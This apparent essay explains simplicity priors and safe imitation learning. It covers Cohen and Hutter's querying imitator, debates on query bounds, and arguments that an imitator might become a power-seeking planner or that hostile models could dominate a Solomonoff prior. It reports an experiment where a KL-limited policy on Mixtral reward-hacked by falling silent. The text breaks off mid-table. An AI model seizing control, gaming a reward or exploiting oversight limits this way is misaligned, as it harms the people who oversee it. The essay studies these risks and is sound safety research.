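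This arithmetic also doesn't depend on when someone thought of the model. Philosophers of science have long asked whether evidence can support a theory that came after it. For example, astronomers knew about the odd drift in Mercury's orbit well before general relativity explained it. Hutter answers that under a simplicity prior, a theory's prior weight depends only on its description length. A theory built to reproduce the evidence piece by piece must be about as long as the shortest description of that evidence, so its low prior weight offsets its good fit.

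### Green, grue and the commuter who reverses

If two models agree about every recorded action, the ratio in the odds formula is 1 and the odds don't change. The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the classic example in 1955. A thing is "grue" if it is green and examined before a certain future date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit any number of emeralds examined before the date equally well, but they disagree about the first emerald dug up after it.

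The rain model of the commuter has rivals of this kind. Each makes the same predictions as the rain model until a particular morning in the next ten years, and the opposite predictions from then on. Specifying the morning takes about 12 bits, since there are some 3,650 to choose from. Suppose the rest of the exception takes another 8 bits. Each rival then has about a millionth of the rain model's weight, and all 3,650 together have about 0.35% of it, so the imitator gives odds of almost 300 to 1 against her reversing her habit in this way. Those odds come entirely from the prior, and another decade of past commutes wouldn't change them, because the rivals would fit those commutes exactly as well.

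If she does reverse on that date, each new morning favours the correct rival by 9 to 1, and the rival overtakes the rain model after seven mornings. The imitator therefore makes bad predictions for about a week, as long as it continues to see what she does. Hostile models, which fit the past and then err on purpose, also depend on agreeing with the correct model about past behaviour, though one error at the right moment might be enough for them.

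Hutter shows that, after a long run of identical observations, the Solomonoff prior gives an exception more probability at a "magic" position such as 2^20 than at a typical position nearby, because the magic position has a much shorter description. An imitator with this prior would give an exception slightly more probability on the commuter's 1,024th morning than on her 1,019th. Hutter admits that this looks odd, but points out that programmers did expect software to fail on 1 January 2000. The total probability of such exceptions is limited, so the imitator can't often give them a high probability.

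### What a code can justify

One argument for why an imitator should prefer "green" to "grue", or a steady commuter to one who reverses, comes from coding. If no model's description is the beginning of another's, the sum of 2^(−length) over all the models cannot exceed 1 (Kraft's inequality), so 2^(−length) can serve as each model's prior weight. An imitator with infinitely many models can't give them all equal weight anyway, and must give very little to most of those far down any list.

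But any prior can also be read as a code that gives short descriptions to the models it favours, as Sterkenburg points out. A prior that favours "grue" is a simplicity prior in a language with a short word for grue. In that language, "green" has the longer definition, because it has to mention the date. So every imitator prefers models that are short in *some* language, but the correspondence between priors and codes gives no reason to choose one language over another.

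Hutter argues, more practically, that a simplicity prior lets a learner come to believe a rule without exceptions. Suppose the commuter has taken the bus on all of the last 100 mornings. A traditional approach, which goes back to Bayes and Laplace, starts by treating every probability of taking the bus as equally plausible. It gives the bus a 99% chance tomorrow, but only a 9% chance on all of the next 1,000 mornings. The rule "she always takes the bus" starts with zero weight and never gains any. If half the prior weight goes to that rule instead, the chance of 1,000 more bus rides rises to 99%. Hutter's own example is the belief that all ravens are black, which people hold after seeing only a tiny fraction of them.

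This is a good reason to give special rules some weight. The usual reason for giving *shorter* rules more weight than longer ones is Solomonoff's bound, which limits how far a mixture over all computable models can fall behind any of them. Sterkenburg objects that the proof doesn't depend on simplicity. The result holds because every computable model has some positive weight, and it would still hold if the weights favoured long descriptions over short ones for the first billion models. Favouring simplicity makes the constant in the bound smaller for simple demonstrators and larger for others.

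### Is the world simple?

A preference for simplicity would be easier to defend if simple patterns were more common. The Solomonoff prior corresponds to a world where they are, because patterns there come from running programs whose bits are chosen by coin toss. A pattern that a 20-bit program can produce will appear about once in a million attempts, while one that needs 1,000 bits will practically never appear. If nature produces patterns in a similar way, simple models will more often be true.

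Real processes don't always resemble a universal computer fed with random bits. *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications* (2022) examines outputs that are simple but rare. In one test, which used a limited kind of machine called a finite-state transducer, prediction accuracy was only 63%. The paper concludes that Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations, remains valid in such settings but that the argument for it is "somewhat weakened". We would still need data about people to find out how simple they are.

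"No free lunch" theorems show that no learner can do well in every possible world. Suppose an imitator gives equal weight to every possible record of bus rides and walks. Whatever the commuter has done so far, half of the remaining weight is on records where she takes the bus next and half on records where she walks. The imitator therefore always gives a probability of one half that she will take the bus, however many trips it has observed.

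Hutter replies that one can apply the equal weights to programs instead of records. Among all programs of some large fixed length, where the bits after the working part are padding, a 20-bit program appears 2^980 times as often as a 1,000-bit program because it leaves 980 more bits for padding. Equal weights on programs therefore produce very unequal weights on records, which makes learning possible. The reply shows that a learner can avoid the theorem's conclusion by making an assumption, but not that the assumption is true.

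### Simplicity without a simple world

*Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, 2026) defends a preference for simplicity without assuming that the truth is simple. The argument concerns learners that choose one rule from a class, where the rule's error rate on past cases is meant to be a fair guide to its error rate on new ones.

For a single rule fixed in advance, the law of large numbers implies that the error rate on the record approaches the true error rate as the record grows. But the learner picks its rule because the rule did well on the record, and in a large class some bad rule may have done well by luck. To guard against this, the learner needs every rule's observed error rate to be close to its true value at the same time. By a standard calculation, about 3,800 recorded choices are enough for 99% confidence that every rule in a class of 2^20 is within five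 percentage points. A class of 2^1000 rules needs about 140,000. If a class contains a rule for every possible sequence of choices, however long, then some rule always fits the record perfectly, and the fit gives no information about how well that rule will predict new choices.

This leads to a method called structural risk minimisation. The learner sorts its rules into classes of increasing richness, then picks the rule with the lowest sum of its error rate on the record and a penalty for the richness of its class. It can therefore choose a simple rule over a richer one that made fewer mistakes on past choices. In return, the learner gets a guarantee about how far its future error rate is likely to exceed its past one. If the commuter is far more complicated than any rule in the simple classes, those rules will have high error rates on the record, and the imitator's designers will probably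 be able to see that it has failed.

The guarantee assumes that past and future cases are independent draws from the same source. This assumption removes most of Goodman's problem, since emeralds that change colour after a certain date do not come from the same source as earlier ones. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023), which sets out an earlier version of the argument, adds that the guarantees are relative to the chosen class. A tiny class of rules that all predict badly still has excellent guarantees, so prior knowledge has to limit how far a learner pursues simplicity.

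*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) discusses this defence but does not accept it, arguing that "simplicity" is vague and that its relevance to decisions is obscure. The vagueness objection seems weak against learning theory, which measures the richness of a hypothesis class exactly. It is much stronger against arguments that favour short descriptions without specifying the language they are written in.

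### How much damage a bad language can do

Defenders of the Solomonoff prior have a standard answer to the problem that description lengths depend on the choice of language. A program in one universal language will run in another with a translator added, so changing the language changes every description length by at most the length of the translator. The demonstrator's complexity and the limit on the imitator's errors therefore change by at most a constant.

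For the commuter, though, the constant can determine what the imitator predicts. If a perverse language makes one of the reversing rivals 20 bits shorter, that rival starts with the same prior probability as the rain model, and no evidence before the date can separate them. The translator's length limits how many such errors an imitator can make over its lifetime, but not when they happen or how much harm each does.

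A badly chosen language does far more damage to an agent that pursues rewards, as Leike and Hutter showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015). They study AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, which uses a universal prior over all computable environments and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. They construct a "dogmatic" prior under which any departure from some chosen policy very probably leads to zero reward forever. AIXI follows that policy as long as the policy's expected rewards don't fall too close to zero, so it never discovers that departing wouldn't have had this result. They also construct a prior under which all actions look equally good to an agent with a fixed lifespan. In the language that defines this prior, every program begins with a string of bits that scrambles the agent's actions. Averaged over all such strings, what happens to the agent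 doesn't depend on what it does.

An imitator that only predicts is much less vulnerable to this problem. Each morning it observes what the commuter did, regardless of what it predicted, so a false model that makes definite forecasts soon loses weight. AIXI, by contrast, observes results only for the actions it takes. An imitator also loses most of this correction if it acts in the demonstrator's place and nobody records what she would have done.

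Hutter concedes that predictions from a short record can depend entirely on the language, but replies that an imitator never has to start from nothing. One can put everything that people already know in front of the commuter's record and let the imitator predict how the whole string continues. With so much data, he argues, the choice among "reasonable" languages matters less. In one of his examples, a learner repeatedly sees the same picture, which takes a million bits to describe. The general bound on its errors is about a million. A sharper bound, which depends only on what the learner doesn't yet know, is small after it has seen one copy. The same reasoning suggests that an imitator that has read a library about people has much less left to learn about one commuter. But someone still has to judge which languages are reasonable, and background knowledge can't distinguish between two models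 that agree about all of it.

### Convergence or computability

A second standard answer to the problem of language is that the choice of language eventually stops mattering. Each version of the Solomonoff prior gives some weight to everything the others consider possible, so with enough data their predictions almost certainly converge.

Sven Neth argues that this answer conflicts with the usual reply to the objection that no computer can evaluate the Solomonoff prior, which is that computers can approximate it. Putnam's argument applies to each approximation, so each gives zero probability to some computable pattern of behaviour, and two approximations may exclude different patterns. In that case, they are not guaranteed to converge, even with unlimited data. Neth concludes that defenders of the prior cannot appeal to both convergence and computability.

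Sterkenburg doubts that we get much guidance from treating the exact Solomonoff prior as the ideal and approximations only as tools for estimating its predictions. With a suitable choice of language and limits on computing time, *any* computable method counts as an approximation to the prior, including one that always predicts the bus. He thinks it is more useful to ask which assumptions a given learner makes and which data they suit. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) is one attempt to investigate this for neural networks.

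A preference for simpler models is defensible because it helps an imitator avoid choosing a model that fits a person's past actions only by chance. Some preference is also unavoidable when several models fit those actions equally well. But the theorems don't establish that the simplest model of a person, in whatever language the imitator uses, is the right one.

### Is a perfect planner simpler than a person?

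Simplicity might even push an imitator towards the wrong model. The machine-learning researcher David Krueger raised this possibility in a 2019 post, *imitation learning considered unsafe*. People make plans, so a flexible learner that prefers simple models should come to imitate them by planning, but it probably won't plan exactly as they do. For example, a person might look only a few steps ahead, while the imitator infers a similar process without that limit. Such a planner might seek power as a means to its goals. Krueger wrote that he had "a significant amount of uncertainty" about how much this matters.

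As Cohen and Hutter reconstruct the argument, "accomplish X optimally" is often simpler to describe than "accomplish X as a human would". An imitator finds that some human actions fit the optimal description, adopts it, and in similar situations acts optimally rather than as a human would. The argument's next step is that, for most goals, acting optimally involves first taking control of humanity.

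They reply that a predictor has to model its whole dataset. Most human actions are plainly not optimal, so the imitator needs a model of human planning anyway. A model that treats people as perfect planners only in contexts A, B and C still has to contain that human model, plus a definition of each context and the goal pursued there. They call this "curiously cumbersome". As with the commuter who reverses on a certain date, the exception makes the model longer without improving any prediction.

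The odds formula shows what would have to happen for Krueger's worry to come true. Suppose an unlimited planner takes 50 fewer bits to describe than a human model. Suppose also that, in recorded situations where the two would act differently, the human model gave the person's actual choice a probability of 50% and the unlimited planner gave it 1%. Each such choice reduces the unlimited planner's advantage by 5.6 bits, so nine of them cancel it, and after 20 the unlimited planner is 63 bits behind.

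The answer therefore depends on whether the record contains situations of this kind. Cohen and Hutter think it is full of them. They argue that if "optimal" means taking over the world to be sure of achieving a goal, no human has ever acted optimally in any context, and even a person who agonises for hours over the wording of a paper is easy to tell apart from such a planner. In their view, the argument switches between two ideas of competence, an everyday one that fits the data and an extreme one that would be dangerous. They also say it is unclear how anyone could assemble a dataset of only optimal actions, since people generally can't recognise which actions are optimal.

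This seems right about the extreme planner, which repeatedly fails to fit the record. It is less conclusive about a planner that looks only slightly further ahead than people do. A travel agent who books one trip at a time may leave no record of how she would trade this year's commission against the next ten years of business. On such questions, a short horizon and a long one may fit the record almost equally well, and the simplicity prior would determine which one the imitator learns. An imitator with a somewhat longer horizon than hers would be a worse copy, but it would still be very different from a planner that seizes control.

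Cohen and Hutter also consider whether a messy learner might settle on the wrong one of two similar descriptions, since removing a limit on planning is a small edit. They answer that training scores each model on its own predictions, not on how close it is to a better model. If a small edit would improve the predictions, an advanced learner will probably make it. That answer works best for a learner that has finished training. A network might well learn planning in general before it learns the limits of human planning, and it would imitate people badly in between.

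### Her goals and her mistakes

Krueger's argument treats a person as a combination of goals and a way of pursuing them. Many researchers would like to recover the goals, so that a machine could help people get what they want instead of copying their mistakes. Inferring people's goals from their behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. Mindermann and Armstrong prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) that a simplicity prior alone can't recover the goals.

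The model describes a person by a reward function R and a planner p. The reward function gives each action in each situation a number representing how much she wants it. The planner turns any reward function into a policy, and contains all her rationality, biases and errors. Her behaviour is the policy π = p(R). The learner observes only π and has to work out which p and R produced it.

Take a commuter who always rides the bus when it rains and always walks when it's dry. At least four descriptions fit her perfectly:

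| What she wants | How she turns wants into actions | What the description needs besides her rule for acting |
|---|---|---|
| To stay dry, and to save the fare on dry days | Fairly sensibly | An account of her wants and her errors, which for a real person is probably long |
| To get wet, and to waste money on dry days | By picking what a sensible person with the opposite wants would pick | The same account with two minus signs |
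| Nothing at all | By following her rule, whatever she wants | Almost nothing |
| To do exactly what her rule prescribes | By taking whatever she wants most at that moment | Almost nothing |

The proof compares description lengths. Applying a planner to a reward function gives a policy, so any pair that fits her must contain enough information to compute her policy. No pair can therefore be much shorter than the policy. The pairs in the last two rows consist of the policy and a few short instructions, so they are about as short as any pair can be. If (p, R) fits, so does the pair that negates both, which is only a few symbols longer. A simplicity prior therefore gives "she wants to stay dry" and "she wants to get wet" nearly the same weight. Watching her for longer doesn't help tell them apart, because the two minus signs cancel in every situation.

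All this holds for languages that can express operations such as negation briefly, which Mindermann and Armstrong call "reasonable". In a contrived language, the sensible description could be the shortest of all. They also conjecture that, for real people, the sensible description is much *longer* than the empty ones. One of their reasons is the amount of detail in human error. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's wants and mistakes would have to include many such facts. It would also have to settle what counts as a mistake. People from different cultures disagree about this, and the same person sometimes judges it differently on different occasions.

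Wrongly inferred goals are dangerous if a machine adopts them and then plans well. A machine that settled on the second row, for example, would work to get the commuter wet. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that the machine needs "normative assumptions", meaning beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. People must already share some of these assumptions, since they often agree when interpreting each other's behaviour.

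None of this makes her *actions* harder to predict. The proof assumes the learner already knows her policy perfectly, and every row of the table gives that same policy. An imitator that follows any one of the four descriptions will board the bus on a wet Monday. A Bayes mixture combines the descriptions instead of selecting one, so the ambiguity doesn't make its predictions worse.

A real imitator has seen her in only some situations, which creates a different problem that the theorem's assumption leaves out. She may take the bus in the rain because she hates getting wet, or because she likes the driver who works on rainy days. Both explanations fit her past behaviour, but they lead to different predictions for a rainy morning with a new driver. Unlike the choice between a goal and its negation, this question could be settled by observing her on one such morning.

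## Theorems for an imitator that acts and can ask for help

An imitator makes a query when it hands a decision back to the demonstrator. For example, on the first rainy morning with a new driver, an imitator that plans the commuter's trips could let her choose, then learn from her choice. Queries matter most for an imitator that acts in the demonstrator's place, because acting well is harder than forecasting well.

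A forecaster that wrongly predicts that the travel agency employee will send a vegetarian client to a steakhouse incurs a few bits of loss, but the error doesn't affect what happens next. An imitator that makes the recommendation itself may then have to deal with an angry client, a situation the employee's record doesn't cover, so its errors can compound.

A low average error doesn't rule out a rare disaster either. Suppose the employee would never recommend the steakhouse, but the imitator gives that recommendation a probability of one in 100,000 each time. Over 100,000 recommendations, this adds only 1.4 bits to the imitator's total log loss. But if the imitator samples its recommendations from these probabilities, it has a 63% chance of sending the client there at least once. Solomonoff's bound is much too loose to rule this out.

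Proofs that assume repeated episodes avoid part of this problem, but Cohen and colleagues point out that many real tasks never restart. A driving program with only one car can't start again after a crash, and a sales representative can't restart her relationship with a real client. The proofs by Cohen and colleagues cover a demonstrator and an environment that never reset, even during training.

### Acting only where the plausible models agree

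Their imitator keeps posterior weights for a set of models, as a Bayes mixture does, but it updates them only on actions that the demonstrator chose. Each step then works as follows:

1. The imitator ranks the models by posterior weight. It keeps each model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. The number α is a threshold that the designers set.
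2. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives.
3. It takes each action with that lowest probability. These probabilities add up to less than 1 if the models disagree, and the imitator uses what is left over as its probability of querying the demonstrator, who then chooses the action.

Suppose the imitator has two models of the travel agency employee, who can recommend an Italian restaurant, a Thai restaurant or the steakhouse. Model A has a posterior weight of 0.9 and model B has 0.1. With α = 0.01, the imitator keeps both.

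| | Italian | Thai | Steakhouse | Query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | – |
| Model B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | – |
| Bayes mixture | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.09 | – |
| Querying imitator | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 |

The imitator asks the employee one time in five. It never chooses the steakhouse itself, because model B gives it zero probability. A Bayes mixture would choose the steakhouse 9% of the time, even if model B were true. If the imitator asks and the employee picks the Thai restaurant, model B's weight rises from 0.10 to 0.16, because it gave that choice a higher probability than model A did.

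If α were 0.2, model B would fall below the threshold. The imitator would then follow model A alone, never ask for help, and recommend the steakhouse one time in ten. A lower threshold makes the imitator more cautious, but it also makes it ask for help more often.

Cohen and colleagues simulated the travel agency with 531,441 models and an α of 10^−14. A simulated client left if the recommendations fit some other set of tastes more than 100 times better than the client's own. Each run had 32,768 steps, about 12,300 of which included a request. Over 20 runs, the imitator averaged 487 queries per run, or about 4% of requests, and no client left. The imitator was also cautious in its choices. After 1,000 steps of one run, the best-supported model gave a certain kind of restaurant a probability of 22% for one client. Another kept model gave it only 11%, so the imitator chose it 11% of the time.

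### What the proofs guarantee

The proofs assume realizability, and w again stands for the true model's prior weight. Cohen noted in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (Cohen, 2021), the forum post that announced the result, that the imitator can be a larger program than the demonstrator and doesn't have to be part of what it models. The strongest theorems also assume that an action has the same effects whoever chose it.

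The theorems depend on the true model staying among the kept ones. The chance that it ever drops out is at most α/w. This is because 1 divided by the true model's posterior weight is positive, starts at 1/w, and never rises on average, so its chance of ever reaching 1/α is at most α/w. Until it does, the imitator keeps the true model. In the travel agency, if all models start with equal weight, the chance of losing the true one is below one in 180 million.

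The imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any of the models it keeps assigns to it. As long as the true model is among them, this probability can't exceed the demonstrator's, so the imitator will never do something on its own initiative that she would never do.

The theorem about queries limits the expected sum, over all time, of the cube of the query probability. The sum is at most

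s = |A| · (24/w + 12) / α³,

where |A| is the number of possible actions. Since the sum is finite, queries must become rarer, but they may never stop. For example, a query probability of 1/√t on step t would satisfy a bound of this kind, and would mean about 2,000 queries in the first million steps.

The main theorem is about bad events. Suppose an event would have a probability P of happening within t steps if the demonstrator made every choice. For extremely small P, the chance that it happens with the imitator in charge, while the true model stays among the kept ones, is at most roughly

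t² · s / (ln(1/P))³.

This goes to zero as P does, so a sufficiently unlikely event stays unlikely. Unlike earlier theorems, this one doesn't need to assume a limit on how bad an outcome could be.

The imitator underestimates the probability of every action, but it can still make an event more likely because the queries add probability. If model B is true, the imitator recommends the Italian restaurant half the time by itself. It also queries the employee 20% of the time, and she picks that restaurant in half of those queries, which raises the total to 60% from her usual 50%. In general, a query probability of θ can raise an action's overall probability by a factor of up to 1 + θ. In the worst case these factors multiply across steps, and a hundred steps with a 20% query probability would allow a factor of about 83 million.

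The bounds are extremely loose. For the travel agency, s is about 2 × 10^50, though the simulation needed only 487 queries. The bound on bad events falls below 1 only when the demonstrator's own chance of causing the event is less than one in 10^(10^19). Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on α "unfortunate" and don't know whether it can be improved. Since α must be smaller than w, the limit on queries grows at least as fast as 1/w⁴.

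### How many queries would a person have to answer?

Christiano questioned this dependence on w in the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. He described N models, one of which is true, and N decisions that could each be catastrophic. On each decision, one model disagrees with all the others. That model is a wrong one on every decision except one. On that decision, the true model disagrees with all the wrong models, which make the same catastrophic prediction.

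The imitator can't tell which decision is which, so it has to query on all N of them. With equal prior weights, w is 1/N, so the number of queries is about 1/w. Cohen accepted that his imitator can't in general make fewer queries than this, and added that the limit he had proved was worse than 1/w.

Christiano thought that the true model of a person probably has a prior weight w below 2^−(10^14), which corresponds to a description of more than 10^14 bits, or 12.5 terabytes. A mixture that only forecasts can still predict well with such a low weight if it has enough data, but an imitator that needs 1/w queries would need more than 2^(10^14) of them, which is infeasible.

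Cohen replied that the example is "pretty preposterous" as a description of the real world, because it requires the wrong models to fail one at a time, whereas most would fail early and in large groups. He guessed that at least half of the models that start with more weight than the true one would mispredict a single ordinary paragraph. If each new piece of data removes half of the rivals, the data needed grows only with log(1/w).

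The original paper similarly suggests letting the demonstrator make the first N choices, then using the resulting posterior weights as the imitator's prior. If half the weight is on models that confidently predicted the wrong action, the true model's weight nearly doubles in one step.

If the true model starts with a weight of 2^−(10^14), its weight must still double about 10^14 times. A person lives for only about 2.5 billion seconds, so nearly all of the evidence would have to come from background data, such as other people's writing. A long text can supply many doublings at once if the true model predicts it much better than its rivals.

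Christiano granted that the number of queries would grow slowly "for a while", but said that the theorem then contributes much less to the argument for safety, and that somebody would have to prove that the wrong models fail in large groups. Cohen agreed, and worried that the only way to formalise the claim might be to write it in mathematics "and name it Assumption 2".

The reply seems right about ordinary wrong models, such as models of people who speak another language. But once those are ruled out, the remaining wrong models fit the background data as well as the true model does, and the number of queries depends on their weight relative to the true model's.

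### A query count that depends on the hostile models

The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy sketched an algorithm in the same discussion that makes this comparison explicit. In the simple case, there are two possible actions and every model is deterministic. Kosoy also assumes the following:

- The true model has a prior weight of at least δ, a known number.
- All hostile models together have a prior weight of at most ε, also known.
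- A predictor that uses only models that aren't hostile is safe.
- Replacing a prediction with a query never makes safe behaviour unsafe.

The imitator discards every model whose weight is below δ. Before each action, it totals the prior weights of the surviving models that predict each option. If one total exceeds the other by more than ε, or if the other is zero, it takes the option with the larger total. Otherwise it queries, and then discards the models that were wrong. Hostile models can change either total by at most ε, so they can't decide which option the imitator takes.

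While the surviving weight is much greater than ε, the imitator queries only if the two totals are nearly equal, so each answer removes about half of the weight. This can happen about log₂(1/ε) times. After that, each query removes at least one model with a weight of at least δ, which can happen about ε/δ times. The total number of queries is therefore of the order of

log(1/ε) + ε/δ.

Suppose δ is 2^−1000 and ε is 2^−990, so that hostile models have up to about a thousand times the true model's weight. The imitator needs a few thousand queries at most. If the number of queries grew with 1/w, the imitator would need 2^1000 of them.

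Christiano agreed that this settles the number of queries for deterministic people. For people who act partly at random, a hostile model can shift the probabilities slightly instead of making an outright error, and he expected the number of queries to grow with the square of ε/δ, to about a million in the example. He also thought there was a significant chance that ε/δ is 2^100 or more, in which case even the deterministic version could need about 10^30 queries. He worried about how much computation the method would need, because efficient learners probably run one model most of the time, and about whether it is safe for many systems to stop and wait for people at once.

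The third assumption is also more questionable than it looks. A commenter in the discussion points out that a series of actions can be dangerous even if each comes from a different harmless model. For example, following half of one sensible plan and then half of another can be disastrous.

It is also unclear how to apply either algorithm to neural networks. One substitute is to train several networks and ask for help when they disagree. Several commenters objected that networks trained in the same way tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement may be weak evidence that they are right. Kosoy suggested starting the networks from different random settings to make them more varied. Cohen accepted that the networks' errors may be correlated, and said he claimed a solution only for idealised Bayesian reasoning.

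### The first time something happens

A Bayes mixture that cannot ask for help has to act even when its models disagree. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, by Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), studies what happens when another system optimises on top of such an imitator.

This arrangement is common in language models. Developers first train a base model to predict human text, then use reinforcement learning to make high-reward behaviour more likely. To prevent strange results, they often limit how far the final policy can move from the base model. They usually measure this distance with the KL divergence, which is the average evidence in the policy's actions that they came from the policy rather than the base model. If the policy always takes an action that the base model gives a probability of one in 1,000, the divergence is about 10 bits.

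A policy can have a small divergence from the imitator but a large divergence from the person. Suppose the travel agency employee would never send a vegetarian to the steakhouse, while the imitator would do so with a probability of one in 1,000. A policy that matches the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the employee.

The main theorem shows that a Bayesian imitator with a simplicity prior must leave openings of this kind. An opening can come from an event that has never happened before, such as a volcanic eruption that closes every airport. For each model of the employee, another makes identical predictions until the eruption and then switches to some simple behaviour, such as sending every client an empty message. If the switch takes 30 extra bits to describe, the second model starts with at least 2^−30 of the first one's weight. As with the commuter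 who reverses her habit, the record can't change this ratio. When the airports close, the mixture therefore gives the empty messages a probability of at least about one in a billion, even if no travel agent would send them.

An imitator that acts on its own probabilities would almost never switch to empty messages, but a reward-seeking policy can do so every time with a total divergence from the imitator of only about 30 bits. After a few empty messages, the models that predicted them have most of the posterior weight, so the mixture assigns high probability to more of them, and each further one adds almost nothing to the divergence. Cohen and Hutter can therefore argue that plain imitators are probably safe and also warn against optimising on top of one.

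In the theorem itself, the simple behaviour is a search for actions that earn nearly the highest possible reward. The divergence is at most the sum of four lengths, in bits:

- a description of the reward function;
- a description of the unprecedented event;
- a description of one number that the search needs, which combines the target reward with the probability the imitator gave to the history so far;
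- a small constant for the search code.

The third length is the hardest to estimate. None of the four lengths depends on how safe the demonstrator is. The theorem implies catastrophe only if we also assume that nearly maximal reward requires something like seizing control of the reward signal, and that the system is clever enough to find out how.

More training data barely helps. It makes the simplest event still to come somewhat more complex, but this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. One reason is that some very distant positions in the record have short descriptions. For example, "the record reaches 2^30 entries" is easy to describe and unprecedented when it happens. Events that matter for travel may be harder to describe, though developers of self-driving cars keep encountering new road conditions despite their enormous datasets.

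### A teacher who stops talking

Cohen, Hutter and colleagues tested part of this argument on Mixtral, an open language model that was close to the state of the art at the time. The base model wrote a student's side of a conversation, and a trained policy wrote the teacher's side. Another program rated how positive the tone of each student reply was, from 0 to 1, and the teacher received this rating as its reward after each reply. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens (words or pieces of words).

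The researchers limited the total divergence of the teacher's policy from Mixtral over a conversation to 10 nats (about 14 bits) in four experiments and 20 nats (about 29 bits) in three. They set aside one of the 10-nat experiments because the policy hadn't learned to earn much reward.

The policies learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and gets a reward of 0.5, and the student tends to fall silent when the teacher does. Short turns also leave room for more turns, and so more rewards. With 20 nats, the policy used much of its allowance early in the conversation to switch to silence, and staying silent then used little more. It also switched from double to single line spacing, which left room for still more rewards. With 10 nats, the policy used almost all of its allowance on the switch to silence and was only moderately successful.

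A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to behaviour with a probability of about one in 22,000 under the base model. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations of this kind would have a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the policy was further from human behaviour than from Mixtral's imitation of it.

They also had GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, compare pairs of conversations:

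| Comparison | Share judged better | Share judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 10-nat policy | Base model, 84.7% | Base model, 71.0% |
| Base model against 20-nat policy | Base model, 88.7% | Base model, 96.0% |
| 10-nat policy against 20-nat policy | 10-nat policy, 82.3% | 10-nat policy, 85.7% |

When conversations were longer but the total limit stayed the same, empty replies were about as frequent as before with a limit of 10 nats and more frequent with 20. A developer who looks only at the average divergence per token would miss this, because that average falls as the conversation gets longer.

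The experiment shows that a policy can easily push a real imitator into simple behaviour that people wouldn't show. It doesn't test whether high-reward behaviour is simple in general. Silence is simple, and it happened to earn a high reward here because of how the rating program scored empty text. Mixtral isn't an exact Bayes mixture, so the result supports the mechanism more than it supports the theorem.

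### Limiting the policy with the lowest probability

The proposed remedy is to measure divergence from the querying imitator instead of from the Bayes mixture. As long as the true model is among the kept ones, the querying imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator would. Any policy's divergence from the imitator is therefore at least as large as its divergence from the demonstrator, so limiting the first to 20 nats also limits the second to 20 nats. If the employee would never send empty messages after an eruption, no policy within the limit can send them either.

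The paper describes this as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do". After the eruption, some kept models may predict that the employee would cancel all bookings, and others that she would rebook everyone by train. The lowest probability that any kept model gives each action could then be zero, so no policy that always acts could stay within the limit. The system must therefore be able to decline to act and let a person decide.

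Nobody knows how to compute a good approximation to this imitator for a large language model. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues think an ensemble of models might be a step in the right direction, but where a catastrophe is possible, they are reluctant to endorse one without a strong argument that it covers all the relevant possibilities. They also concede that keeping a system close to human behaviour could limit how far it surpasses people.

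Replacing KL divergence with total variation distance, another common measure, would make matters worse. Total variation distance adds up the differences between two sets of probabilities, so raising an action's probability from 0% to 0.1% counts the same as raising it from 50% to 50.1%. The paper proves that under a limit on total variation distance, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise the reward, even if the base policy is a perfect copy of a trustworthy person.

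### Power that nobody has had

Total control over humanity would also be an unprecedented situation. Cohen and Hutter argue that imitators are safe because no human has ever had such control, and they add that very few people would accept extinction if they had it. One objection is that nobody has gained total control because nobody has been able to, so its absence from the record is little evidence of how many people would take it if they could. The record contains no examples of people with that opportunity, and an imitator's predictions about them therefore depend on how its models extend the record.

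This is a serious gap in the argument from the record. The gap is smaller if the imitator gains power gradually, because the record contains many people with a little more power than they had before, and the imitator would have to resemble them at each stage. Most people also seem to have good reasons not to want everyone else dead, however much power they hold. But wanting to rule is much more common than wanting extinction, and an imitator that faithfully copied an ambitious person might seize control without killing anyone.

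Queries don't remove the problem. When the kept models disagree about what a person would do with total power, the querying imitator would hand the decision to its demonstrator, who would then hold that power. The theorem on bad events compares what the imitator does with what the demonstrator would do in the same position. If the demonstrator would probably abuse such power, P is large, and the theorem gives no protection.

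## How complex a model of the whole world must be, and whether hostile models could win

How many queries an imitator needs depends on how much prior weight the hostile models have compared with the true one. A simplicity prior gives more weight to models with shorter descriptions, so a hostile model whose description is 30 bits shorter than the true model's has about a billion times as much weight.

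### Laws, a place and a reading rule

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) lists four ways for a program to predict what a person will type next. It could simulate the person and her immediate surroundings, or the whole Earth, or the whole universe from the beginning of time. It could also simulate a different universe whose inhabitants are simulating ours.

A program that simulates the whole universe may well be shorter than one that simulates only the Earth, because description length depends on a program's instructions, not its running time. A program that starts from today's Earth has to list what is on it. The universe may have begun in a simple state and followed simple laws ever since, in which case a short program would eventually produce the Earth.

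But the imitator needs a prediction about one commuter, so its world model must also contain instructions for finding her. The description therefore has three parts:

- the laws, together with the state in which the world began;
- the place where the data arise, such as this commuter in this city on this planet;
- the reading rule, which turns physical events at that place into the symbols of the record, such as a 1 when she boards a bus.

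Charlie Steiner, who writes about AI alignment, gave rough numbers for such a model in 2022. In his example, the observer is a person or a computer trying to explain everything it has ever sensed.

| What the bits describe | Steiner's figure | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
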